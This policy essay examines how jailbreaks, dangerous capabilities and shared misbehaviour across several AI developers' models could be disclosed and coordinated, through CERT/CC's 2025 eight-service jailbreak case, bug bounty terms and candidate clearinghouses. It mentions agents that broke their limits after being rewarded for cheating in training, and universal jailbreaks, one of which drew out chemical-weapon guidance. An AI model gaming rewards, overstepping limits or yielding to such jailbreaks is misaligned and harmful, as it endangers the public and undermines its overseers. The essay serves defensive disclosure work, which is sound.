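Software coordinators rarely have a complete list of affected vendors. For the flaws in Log4j, the logging software affected by Log4Shell, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors and was fairly sure it had missed more than a few. The developers of frontier models are easier to list, and a finder with a shared bypass can try it on each company's public product. Businesses that run altered copies of open-weight models are harder to list, because the original developers may not know who they are.

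For a shared tendency, the list has to include some organisations that don't sell models. For example, an early warning to the testing contractor Irregular could have protected Anthropic, Meta and Google. The list should also cover unreleased models, which only their developers can check.

A list of developers whose models share a dangerous capability goes out of date, because each model that catches up with the leading ones may add another developer to it.

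Supporters of the analogy can reply that publication will reach any developers the coordinator missed. CERT/CC relies on its public announcements to reach vendors it could not identify, and expects the resulting contacts to help in later cases. This approach works for a bypass once the main developers have repaired their safeguards, and for a tendency almost immediately. But announcing a capability also informs attackers, and there may be no repair to wait for before publishing. A coordinator would do better to keep the case open and brief each new developer as its models approach the capability. That would require permanent staff and regular testing, which ordinary disclosure cases do not need.

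### Acting on the notice

Developers that host their own models are well placed to act on a shared bypass. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* notes that companies selling software as an online service can often fix it for most customers quickly, and the same is largely true of hosted models. The guide contrasts these services with internet-connected devices, some of which need new firmware or physical replacement and may never get it.

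Open-weight models are a harder case than those devices because the person who would have to install a new safeguard may be the person it is meant to stop. Software patching works largely because the people who install the patch are the ones at risk, and even the owner of a vulnerable camera would benefit from a fix.

Even the developer of a hosted model has no complete fix for a dangerous capability, but software vendors often lack one for a vulnerability too. FIRST's definition of remediation covers any change that removes or mitigates a vulnerability, including a change to the documentation, and the 2008 DNS patch only made guessing harder for attackers. By that standard, stronger safeguards and narrower access count as remediation, although the capability remains and a later jailbreak could still expose it. A procedure built around vendors also tends to bring in outside defenders late.

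When models share a tendency, some remedies are much faster than others. A tester can block internet access by changing a setting. If models have the tendency because they earned rewards for cheating during training, as the investigations by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest, removing it may take a new round of training. A coordinator could reasonably ask testers to block internet access within days, but should not delay publication until models are retrained.

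### Who gains more from the notice

FIRST warns software vendors that one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in another vendor's product. A fix to a hosted AI model reveals less. When a developer changes a classifier on its own servers, outsiders have no code to examine and see only that a request that used to work now fails. People who already have the jailbreak will try it on other models, but everyone else learns almost nothing. Developers could therefore block a shared jailbreak one at a time with less risk than the vendors of 2008 would have run. A report of the jailbreak is more sensitive than the fix because it has to contain a working example, which may still work on every model that has not yet been fixed.

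A notice about a capability can do harm even if it never leaks. A software vendor gains nothing from having a flaw in its product, but an AI developer that learns its rivals' models can do something powerful and dangerous may decide to catch up. A good set of test questions would let it measure its progress.

A coordinator could reduce that risk by giving out less detail at first, as CERT/CC did with its survey in 2008. It could ask developers for their results on a broad range of tests, then discuss the relevant test only with those whose models scored highly on it. That would protect the finding better than a full report would, but a developer may treat a routine survey as less urgent than a warning.

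Openness has helped with a tendency shared across developers' models, since OpenAI's public account of its incident led Anthropic to discover its own. A private notice to a few leading developers might have reached Anthropic just as quickly, but it would have missed many of the organisations that run or test agents. A public account might teach an attacker how to provoke an agent into breaking its limits, but that risk seems smaller than the risk of other testers repeating the mistake.

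### Whether the recipients want to act

CERT/CC's advice on uncooperative vendors draws on Robert Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, about games that the same players play repeatedly. A player may do best by acting selfishly in a single round, but players who cooperate can do better over many rounds because others cooperate in return. CERT/CC therefore reminds vendors that there will be another case, and that other vendors will probably leave a company out of it if that company keeps publishing early.

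This threat works only on vendors that want to hear about the next flaw. Software vendors generally do, because flaws harm their paying customers. A jailbreak mostly harms people other than the developer's customers, and some customers would welcome weaker safeguards. FIRST also lists competitive advantage among the reasons software vendors withhold information from one another, and AI developers compete at least as hard.

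In the earlier example of three equally capable models, one repair achieves nothing unless the other two developers make theirs. Suppose that a repair costs each developer *c*, and that each gains *b* if all three make it. If the other two have repaired their safeguards, the third gains *b* − *c* by doing the same. If either has not, it loses *c* by making the repair. When *b* is greater than *c*, each developer will act if it trusts the others to act, and a coordinator can build that trust by collecting commitments and checking them. When nearly all the benefit goes to the public, so that *b* is less than *c*, every developer is better off if nobody makes the repair, and reminding them that they will deal with one another again does not change that.

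CERT/CC puts stronger pressure on vendors by setting a deadline, after which it publishes the flaw. Customers can then protect themselves or change products. In 2004 it advised people to use a different browser because of a flaw in the most popular one. The potential victims of a biological attack can't protect themselves by changing products, since they may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Naming the developer that failed to act would pressure it, but would also tell attackers which model to use.

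Developers may still act out of concern for their reputation. In 2026 four leading companies publicly acknowledged embarrassing incidents within two months of one another. This is evidence that they are willing to disclose problems, but the incidents involved a tendency that had disrupted the companies' own tests and harmed other businesses. A developer has less reason to volunteer that its model is good at something dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that various kinds of finders face several disincentives to reporting such capabilities to government.

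### When secrecy ends

A software embargo no longer serves its purpose once a patch exists, because users need to hear about the flaw to know they should install the patch. An embargo on a bypass shared by several hosted models reaches a similar point when the last developer repairs its safeguards. But users don't have to install anything, so the developers may see no reason to publish at all.

CERT/CC's defence of deadlines partly answers this. In its experience, people who find flaws often feel they must release the details themselves if nobody else publishes responsibly, and the same could happen with jailbreaks. Publication would also reach developers missing from the coordinator's list and let outsiders check whether the repairs worked.

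A shared tendency needs only a short embargo, long enough to confirm the facts, warn any organisation attacked by an agent, and close the route the agent used.

A shared capability has no comparable date. Secrecy may end when another finder publishes or a freely available model acquires the same ability, and the coordinator controls neither. CERT/CC makes the same point about software, where every embargo depends on people who never agreed to it. The coordinator could instead tie the disclosure date to defenders' preparations. This works reasonably well in cybersecurity, where the same models help defenders, but in biology the preparations may take years, and several competing companies are unlikely to keep a secret that long.

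The coordinator could then announce on a fixed date that several models had the capability, so that lawmakers and others could respond, while keeping the test questions and the models' answers private. Attackers would still learn from the announcement what to ask for, so before setting the date, the coordinator would need to know how well the developers' safeguards withstood attempts to obtain it.

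## Attempts to notify several AI developers at once

The software procedure suits shared jailbreaks better than shared capabilities, and the best-documented attempt to use it for AI concerned two jailbreaks. There is little record of earlier attempts. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes how Boucher and colleagues reported one flaw to several companies that sold language-processing models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

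Developers also tried warning one another directly. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an undated page from about 2023, Anthropic said it was piloting a process with other AI laboratories for sharing significant risks and their remedies. It promised to share what it learned with governments and other laboratories, but did not name its partners or describe any notice they had exchanged.

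### Two jailbreaks and eight services

On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published the note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211). David Kuszmar had reported a jailbreak that worked on eight services: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, X's Grok, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Jacob Liddle had reported another that worked on all of them except Meta AI. CERT/CC handled both reports as one case. Almost the same wording worked on every affected service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

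CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, which gave them 50 days before publication, slightly more than the usual 45. It notified Meta on 18 March, 38 days before publication, and X on 8 April, only 17 days before. CERT/CC does not explain the delays. The finders may have tested Grok later than the other services, or CERT/CC may have had trouble reaching the right people at X.

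The list of vendors does not include Microsoft, although Copilot is one of the eight services, so readers cannot tell whether anyone notified the company. Copilot relied heavily on OpenAI's models at the time, so a fix by OpenAI may have protected it. But Microsoft would have needed to know about the problem to make any necessary changes to Copilot's own safeguards.

Only DeepSeek has a statement on record. On 27 March, three weeks after the notice, it replied that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and hidden instructions shown in the report, so no real information had leaked. DeepSeek considered this a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the model's architecture. CERT/CC marks the company "Not Affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak and "Unknown" for Liddle's, but lists its service among those affected by both.

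DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked. The disagreement seems to have been about what to call it. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability includes traditional jailbreaks.

CERT/CC reports that various affected vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it does not name those vendors, say when they made the changes or report any later test. The entries for the other six developers all read "Unknown" and include no statement.

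### What the blank entries mean

A simpler case from three months earlier suggests that a blank entry is weak evidence that a vendor didn't respond. Kuszmar had found a different jailbreak in ChatGPT, which CERT/CC handled as VU#733789. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025) records that CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published on 30 January 2025, 45 days later. CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak several times in its own tests. OpenAI mitigated the problem, and a spokesperson thanked Kuszmar in a statement that CERT/CC printed. Yet OpenAI's entry in the vendor list still reads "Unknown", with no statement received.

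Anthropic, Google and the others may therefore have replied and made repairs in 2025 without their entries showing it, or some may have done nothing. The version of the note meant for other organisations' software is even less informative. CERT/CC warns in this file that it records only whether a vendor is known to be affected or known not to be, and DeepSeek is the only vendor with a status. A company that relied on the file to check its suppliers would learn only that DeepSeek was unaffected by one of the jailbreaks.

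The single-vendor case was also easier to verify because CERT/CC had one product to test and one company to ask about the repair. For the eight services, CERT/CC gives no model versions or success rates and does not say who tested each service. The finding is plausible, but a finder would need much more evidence than CERT/CC published to show that a serious hazard affects a whole class of models.

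The 2025 case shows that a coordinator can send one report to seven competing developers, including a Chinese and a French company, and keep it unpublished for seven weeks. CERT/CC mentions no leak during that time. There is much less evidence that the procedure led the developers to fix their services. Developers change their safeguards often, so some services might have stopped responding to the jailbreaks anyway. It is also unclear whether the developers compared fixes or each worked alone. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral had also released open-weight models, which are not affected by changes to a hosted service.

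The stakes were also fairly low. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but thought their systemic nature increased the risk. It also outlined both techniques in the public note. Publishing a similar outline of a jailbreak that reliably helped with a pathogen would be reckless if even one capable model were still vulnerable to it.

### One report for many recipients

Finders who do not use a coordinator have to contact each developer themselves. Longpre and colleagues, two of whom work at CERT, compared twelve reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. AI researchers had come to them several times with a flaw that affected more than one developer's models and asked where to report it. The answer was often to use several systems, each with its own form. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, and the one from MITRE,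 a nonprofit that does research for the US government, had 53. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Eight of the twelve systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same weakness, which they attribute partly to competition. AI researchers were also less likely than software security experts to have heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC, so a finder might tell one company and assume that was enough.

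Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this on their forms. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether it has weeks or hours to repair the flaw.

FLARE-AI is an open-source website on which a finder writes one report for many recipients. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it to do harm intentionally, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site does not accept reports of such material and directs the finder to the proper authorities. For other reports, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, though a detailed report can fill up to 30.

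When the finder names the models involved, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, which can include several developers, CERT/CC, government agencies and incident databases. The finder chooses among them, and the site is designed to send each one a copy of the report in a format that the recipient's software can process. Finders who prefer to contact people privately can download the report instead. By default, the site keeps no copy.

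Sending one report to several developers through a shared site would save a lot of typing, but it fits poorly with CERT/CC's advice to share an embargoed secret with as few people as possible. According to Zhu and colleagues, the site preselects developers, coordinators and databases based on the report's contents. Some incident databases exist to make problems public, so a finder with a working biology jailbreak would have to remember to remove them from the list.

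After a report has been delivered, somebody still has to check the finding, ask each developer for a repair date, and decide what to do when a developer is late. FLARE-AI leaves that work to the recipients, so its value for a finding that affects many developers' models depends heavily on whether a coordinator such as CERT/CC receives the report and takes the case.

Zhu and colleagues launched the site on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, which they did not name. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as routing reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but the launch announcement mentions CERT/CC only as a possible recipient and does not confirm that delivery there had begun. The announcement also gives no figures for the site's use.

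The evidence that FLARE-AI works is also preliminary. Security researchers tried early versions by writing up real flaws they had found before, and their complaints about confusing terms and missing options led to improvements. These trials tested the form, but not whether developers would act on the reports. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting and coordination to future research.

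The developers they consulted were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. That list omits DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral and X, four of the eight companies in CERT/CC's 2025 case. At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to organisations that had agreed to receive them, so a finder would have to contact any other company directly.

### What the bounty terms allow

A better form is little help to a finder who has promised one developer to tell nobody else. The leading developers direct people with serious jailbreaks to private bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws and usually require that promise. Many other companies don't want jailbreak reports through their bounties. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws, though only 8 per cent of those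 that provide models lacked one. Even companies with a channel may not accept jailbreaks, which were among the least accepted kinds of AI flaw, at 27 per cent.

OpenAI (2026) left jailbreaks out of the public Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March 2026, although it may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. It handles biology jailbreaks in a private programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) made that programme ongoing and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the NDA covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

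Anthropic has a similar private bounty. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants to reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without consent. They consider it legally unclear whether someone who has signed either company's agreement may report the same jailbreak to another developer. Many people in that position will probably stay silent, because they would bear the legal risk while others benefited.

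Anthropic's terms for ordinary security flaws are more generous. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. In an earlier policy, which it closed that month, Anthropic (2026) went further and asked finders to send a separate report to every affected AI company. But both documents exclude jailbreaks and direct finders to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise covers them.

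The current terms also ask researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. A finder could probably satisfy both clauses by telling a rival about the flaw in the rival's product without mentioning Anthropic's. The terms allow Anthropic to share the details of a report with third parties when this is needed to deal with the flaw, so it could warn other developers on the finder's behalf, but it has not committed to doing so.

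Anthropic publishes an address for reporting jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go slightly too far when they argue that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to report a biology jailbreak. But a researcher who writes to that address has little assurance of legal protection. Testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's rules of use, and the developer's promise not to sue researchers may not cover work that its security programme excludes.

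Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 gives the clearest permission to warn rival developers. Anthropic announced it together with the draft severity scale, after the US government's intervention over the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. The programme covers only cyber jailbreaks and pays nothing.

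Google excludes jailbreaks from the AI reward programme it launched in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks users to report these issues through its products, where it can collect details of the model and context. It has also argued that solving them takes long-term work across several disciplines.

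This argument has some merit, because a bounty works best when each report leads to a separate repair, and a company that paid for every jailbreak could end up paying for hundreds of variations on one weakness. But Google could decline to pay for jailbreaks and still give finders a proper way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in its products and found a thumbs-down button with a few categories and a form for illegal content. Neither let them explain a jailbreak rather than complain about one answer, and neither came with any assurance that Google would act.

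xAI, the developer of Grok, since renamed SpaceXAI, also kept jailbreaks out of its paid bounty. In the instructions it published for researchers, xAI asked for them by email instead. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One unanswered message cannot show how the company treats reports in general, but this one described about as serious a failure as a safeguard can have.

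Google and SpaceXAI seem to need good reporting channels more than their rivals do. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak using FAR.AI's tools (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 across every field tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

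Four models are too few to show that bounties make safeguards stronger, and a company that spends heavily on safeguards will probably spend more on bounties too. FAR.AI also has a stake in the matter, since Gleave runs it and it tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Its more useful finding is that every weakness involved a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. In such cases, sharing the defence may help more than sharing another example of the jailbreak.

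### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to want some secrecy. Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help attackers. Biology reports are especially sensitive because they may contain hazardous answers as well as the jailbreak that produced them. OpenAI also judges entries against a fixed set of questions, which would be less useful as a test if participants published them.

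These are reasons to keep a jailbreak from the public, but not from another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's rule on resolved jailbreaks is an example. Once Anthropic has blocked a jailbreak, much of the remaining danger in publishing it is that it may still work on another developer's model. Telling that developer privately is the obvious way to reduce the danger.

Companies may also have less admirable motives. A successful universal jailbreak embarrasses a developer that advertises its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, although it later retreated from that position. This is fair evidence that AI companies worry about liability, but it doesn't show why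 SpaceXAI failed to answer an email, since the inbox may have been badly staffed.

Broad NDAs may also mean that developers hear about fewer flaws. Under the older custom in software security, finders kept quiet for a few months and could still talk privately to other affected companies. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company about its own faults, particularly without guaranteed payment. Users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's biology bounty have no recourse if the company rejects their submission. One wrote that the subject interested them but the NDA was a lot to ask. These few comments don't show how many skilled researchers stay away, and developers don't publish figures that would.

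Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the NDAs but narrow them. Researchers would still have to keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but could describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also tell governments and any other developer whose model the jailbreak affects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to make more use of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, and eventually want an independent clearinghouse to pass on reports.

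The exception for other developers seems the easiest of these changes to make, since Anthropic already allows it for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between its cyber and biology terms to outside pressure, because the government had acted over Fable 5's cyber capabilities. Anthropic could reply that biology calls for more caution, since defenders can patch a program much faster than they can develop a vaccine. That would be a reason to restrict publication more tightly in biology, but it would also make it more urgent to warn every developer whose model can give the same help.

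### One jailbreak and four developers

Suppose a researcher discovers a universal biology jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. If she joins OpenAI's bounty first, she may earn $50,000, but telling the other three without OpenAI's consent could break her agreement. She can email Anthropic and SpaceXAI without signing anything, but she has little assurance that either will act. She would have to submit her report to Google through a feedback tool made for complaints about single answers.

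She could instead go to CERT/CC before signing an NDA. It contacted all four companies behind these services in 2025, and its rules would leave her free to tell anyone else. But CERT/CC might decline the case, and she might lose the reward. She would need to agree with it beforehand on what it would publish and when. Its usual 45-day limit was adequate for the low-severity jailbreaks of 2025, but here a public description could be dangerous if one of the four developers had not yet fixed the problem.

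## Who could bring the developers together

CERT/CC handled the two jailbreaks of 2025 with little more than a list of contacts and a publication date. A dangerous capability in several developers' models would be harder to coordinate. Checking the finding might require specialists, models with their safeguards off and a secure place to store the models' answers. The useful responses, such as delaying a release, would also cost a developer much more than adjusting a classifier. Seven bodies, some already operating and some only proposed, could do part of this work.

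### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues proposed the most detailed plan for such a coordinator, Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, in June 2024. They revised it as they interviewed 66 experts from governments, companies, think tanks and universities. They want Congress to assign a US government office to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass the serious ones to people who can act on them.

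Under this plan, developers, the testing organisations they hire, independent researchers and government testers would report a dangerous capability to the model's developer and to the coordinator. The coordinator's staff would identify the kind of danger, judge its urgency and send the report to a working group of defenders for that danger. An agency with relevant experience would lead each group. The Department of Energy might lead on nuclear weapons, for example, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on cyberattacks. AI companies, firms that rent out computing power and makers of synthetic DNA could also take part. Reports of a threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council. If no agency was responsible for a danger, such as a model that can copy itself onto other computers, the coordinator would manage it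 until one took over.

The plan gains time only while potential attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. It stops gaining time once they learn about the capability and a public model with weak safeguards has it.

O'Brien and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies. They estimate an initial budget of about $8 million, enough for 15 staff. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which would pay for sorting reports but not for repeating many biology tests, so the office would have to rely on government testers for those.

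The plan responds to four gaps that O'Brien and colleagues found in the American system:

- **Evaluation.** Existing tests may miss dangerous capabilities, and experts disagree about which capabilities count. A test written for one company's model may also be hard to run on another's, which is a particular problem for a class-wide finding.
- **Reporting.** Companies fear that government will leak their secrets or punish them for what they report. Employees and contractors who have signed NDAs lacked legal protection, and an independent researcher had no obvious office to contact.
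- **Coordination.** Developers had to report some test results under the 2023 executive order, but the order relied on a law that the government had used mainly for limited surveys of the defence industry. The office that received the results was not set up to distribute them widely.
- **Defence.** Agencies were only starting to plan for dangers from AI, and nobody clearly owned newer ones such as deception by a model.

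O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the plan with an invented case. Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security and restricts the model. Agencies then work with the developer to find and patch flaws across several industries. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but does little damage.

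In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, nobody warns a rival developer. Their plan does allow for this, since the government could order tests of other models trained on a similar scale, but that is one entry in a long list of possible responses. A coordinator handling findings that apply to a whole class of models would have to make such tests routine.

The first half of the story came fairly close to happening in 2026. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, recounts how Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and gave defenders controlled access through a collaboration called Project Glasswing. But government and industry had no standard process to follow, and Hersman compares their improvised dealings to a "pickup game". The story's one-year head start also seems too long, because open-weight models now follow closely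 behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

President Trump widened one of the gaps in January 2025 when he revoked the 2023 order, which ended the compulsory reports. The US AI Safety Institute, one of four offices that O'Brien and colleagues considered for the role of coordinator, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. CAISI still tests models for the Commerce Department, but Congress has not created the coordinator. Other gaps have narrowed, as leading companies have agreed to share some findings with one another and the government has begun to build its own tests of cyber capabilities.

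### Six requirements and seven candidates

O'Brien and colleagues want a coordinator with technical expertise, good connections, impartiality and strong security. These qualities are harder to achieve when a finding concerns many developers' models, and six requirements follow.

The coordinator must be able to reach every affected developer. In the earlier example of three equally capable models, attackers lost nothing until all three developers had repaired their safeguards, so a coordinator that could reach only two would have prevented no attacks. The coordinator also needs the developers' trust, because they have to admit weaknesses and answer questions about unreleased models.

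The coordinator needs a safe way to reproduce the finding and secure systems for handling the hazardous details. It should be independent of the developers, which may want to play down a problem, and preferably of any government that might favour its own country's developers or want to use the capability itself.

Finally, everyone involved needs legal protection. Companies worry about liability and trade secrets, but finders and testers also face risks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that making an illegal drug to prove that a model can design it is a crime. Someone who prompts a model to work out nuclear secrets could be charged under laws written long before such models existed.

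Two candidates, CERT/CC and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry nonprofit), already pass findings between companies. CNAS proposes a US government process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect government networks. The Treasury has had a clearinghouse for software flaws since July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, and Hersman argues for an "AI threat fusion center" linking government and AI companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

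| Candidate | Reach | Trust | Reproducing a finding | Secure handling | Independence | Legal cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC (working) | Wide, including Chinese and French developers | Good in software, little tested in AI | Jailbreaks, but probably not biology | Proven for software flaws | Good | Little |
| Frontier Model Forum (working) | Six members | Fairly good among members | Members can test their own models | Purpose-built | Weak | Fairly good |
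| CAISI with the NSA (proposed) | Mostly US developers | Strained | Strong | Strong | From companies only | Partial |
| Treasury clearinghouse (working) | Unclear | Untested | Software flaws only | Unclear | From companies only | Unclear |
| Independent clearinghouse (proposed) | Developers that join | Probably good among finders | With outside specialists | Would vet finders | Fairly good | Contracts |
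| Threat fusion center (proposed) | Probably US developers | Would have to be built | Unclear | Probably strong | From companies only | Unclear |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Three founders | Probably good among founders | Perhaps through auditors | Unclear | Weak | Unclear |

### CERT/CC and the Frontier Model Forum

CERT/CC has the best record of reaching developers, as its 2025 case showed. It doesn't sell models or regulate the companies that do. The US Defense Department sponsors its parent institute, which might worry a foreign developer, but DeepSeek still answered.

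CERT/CC's weakness is in checking hazardous findings. Its analysts could repeat a jailbreak in ChatGPT, but judging whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen takes a different kind of expert. CERT/CC would need a partner to assess the biology and a publication rule other than its usual 45 days.

The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite strengths. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) can test their own models with the safeguards off and ask their own specialists about the results. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that the Forum had previously arranged for researchers at other firms to be told about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

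The agreement covers vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, and threats to the models themselves, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access. It also covers "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as those involving biological weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy. The Forum is therefore the only working candidate with an explicit arrangement for telling rival developers about a dangerous capability.

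The agreement also limits what a company may do with information from a rival. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats
- developing models more safely
- planning for incidents
- evaluating models
- strengthening safeguards
- safety research
- writing safety guidance
- monitoring for misuse
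- finding weaknesses in the company's own systems

Each is restricted to safety or security. A member may use a rival's test questions to check whether its own model is dangerous, but not to make the model better at answering them.

This rule partly answers the worry that a warning about a capability will encourage competitors to catch up, but it is hard to enforce. A company can keep a set of questions away from the team that trains its models, but its managers can't forget that a rival has achieved something. None of the nine uses clearly allows a member to warn an outside defender, such as a seller of synthetic DNA. The Forum might permit a warning in a particular case, but a coordinator of capability findings would need to warn such defenders regularly.

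The Forum describes the first year as promising. It reports that shared information led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms and helped produce resources against misuse. It doesn't say how many notices there were or how many concerned capabilities, and it doesn't describe any repairs. Its members have reasons to keep the details secret, but they could publish totals without revealing any jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for such figures. Without these totals, outsiders can't tell whether members use the agreement often or hardly at all.

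The more serious limit is that the Forum does not include every affected developer. Five of the eight companies whose services appeared in CERT/CC's 2025 case are members, but DeepSeek, Mistral and SpaceXAI are not. A notice sent only to members would not have reached SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak of the four models that FAR.AI tested. The Forum plans to include other frontier developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

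Bringing in governments could make members more cautious. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to a legal duty to report. The Forum's members also fund it and compete with one another, so a finder outside the industry may doubt that it would press one of them to act. It works better for exchanging findings and defences between developers than for judging whether they have done enough.

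### The government candidates

CNAS would give the government a larger role. CAISI and the NSA would meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would receive a report, reproduce the attack and variations on it, try it on models from across the industry, grade its severity, share information within the US government and authorise public disclosure.

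This is the strongest candidate for checking a finding. CAISI already tests models before release, and the NSA can handle classified material. Trying each reported jailbreak on several companies' models would also show whether it was class-wide, which finders often can't establish alone. But the list of tasks doesn't include telling the other affected developers. The monthly meetings could be used for that, although a working jailbreak shouldn't have to wait for the next one.

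Trust is a greater difficulty. Hersman writes that trust between the government and the AI companies was low after the suspension of Fable 5, and developers may hesitate to bring bad news to officials who recently shut down a competitor's product. The NSA also conducts espionage, so a foreign developer has an obvious reason not to send it details of an unrepaired weakness. Developers might trust CAISI more if it acted alone. O'Brien and colleagues noted that its predecessor belonged to a standards agency rather than a regulator, which could make companies less afraid of reporting to it.

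The government has two programmes that divide the work differently from the CNAS proposal. Both come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, more than three weeks before CNAS published its proposal.

Section 2(d) of the order told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, with advice from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Under the text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse coordinates scans for software vulnerabilities, finds and confirms them, and organises repairs and the distribution of patches. AI companies supply the tools for finding flaws in other companies' software. The section does not cover a model's dangerous capabilities or mention biology.

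CERT/CC argues that an AI model is software and that a jailbreak is a vulnerability in it. On that argument, a generous reading might cover a report of a shared jailbreak. It would not cover a report that five models can guide a novice through work with a pathogen, because that capability is not a software vulnerability and there is no patch to distribute.

The government launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that it had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities from across industries. The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes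 that the administration had not specified who would run it daily or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order companies to make them.

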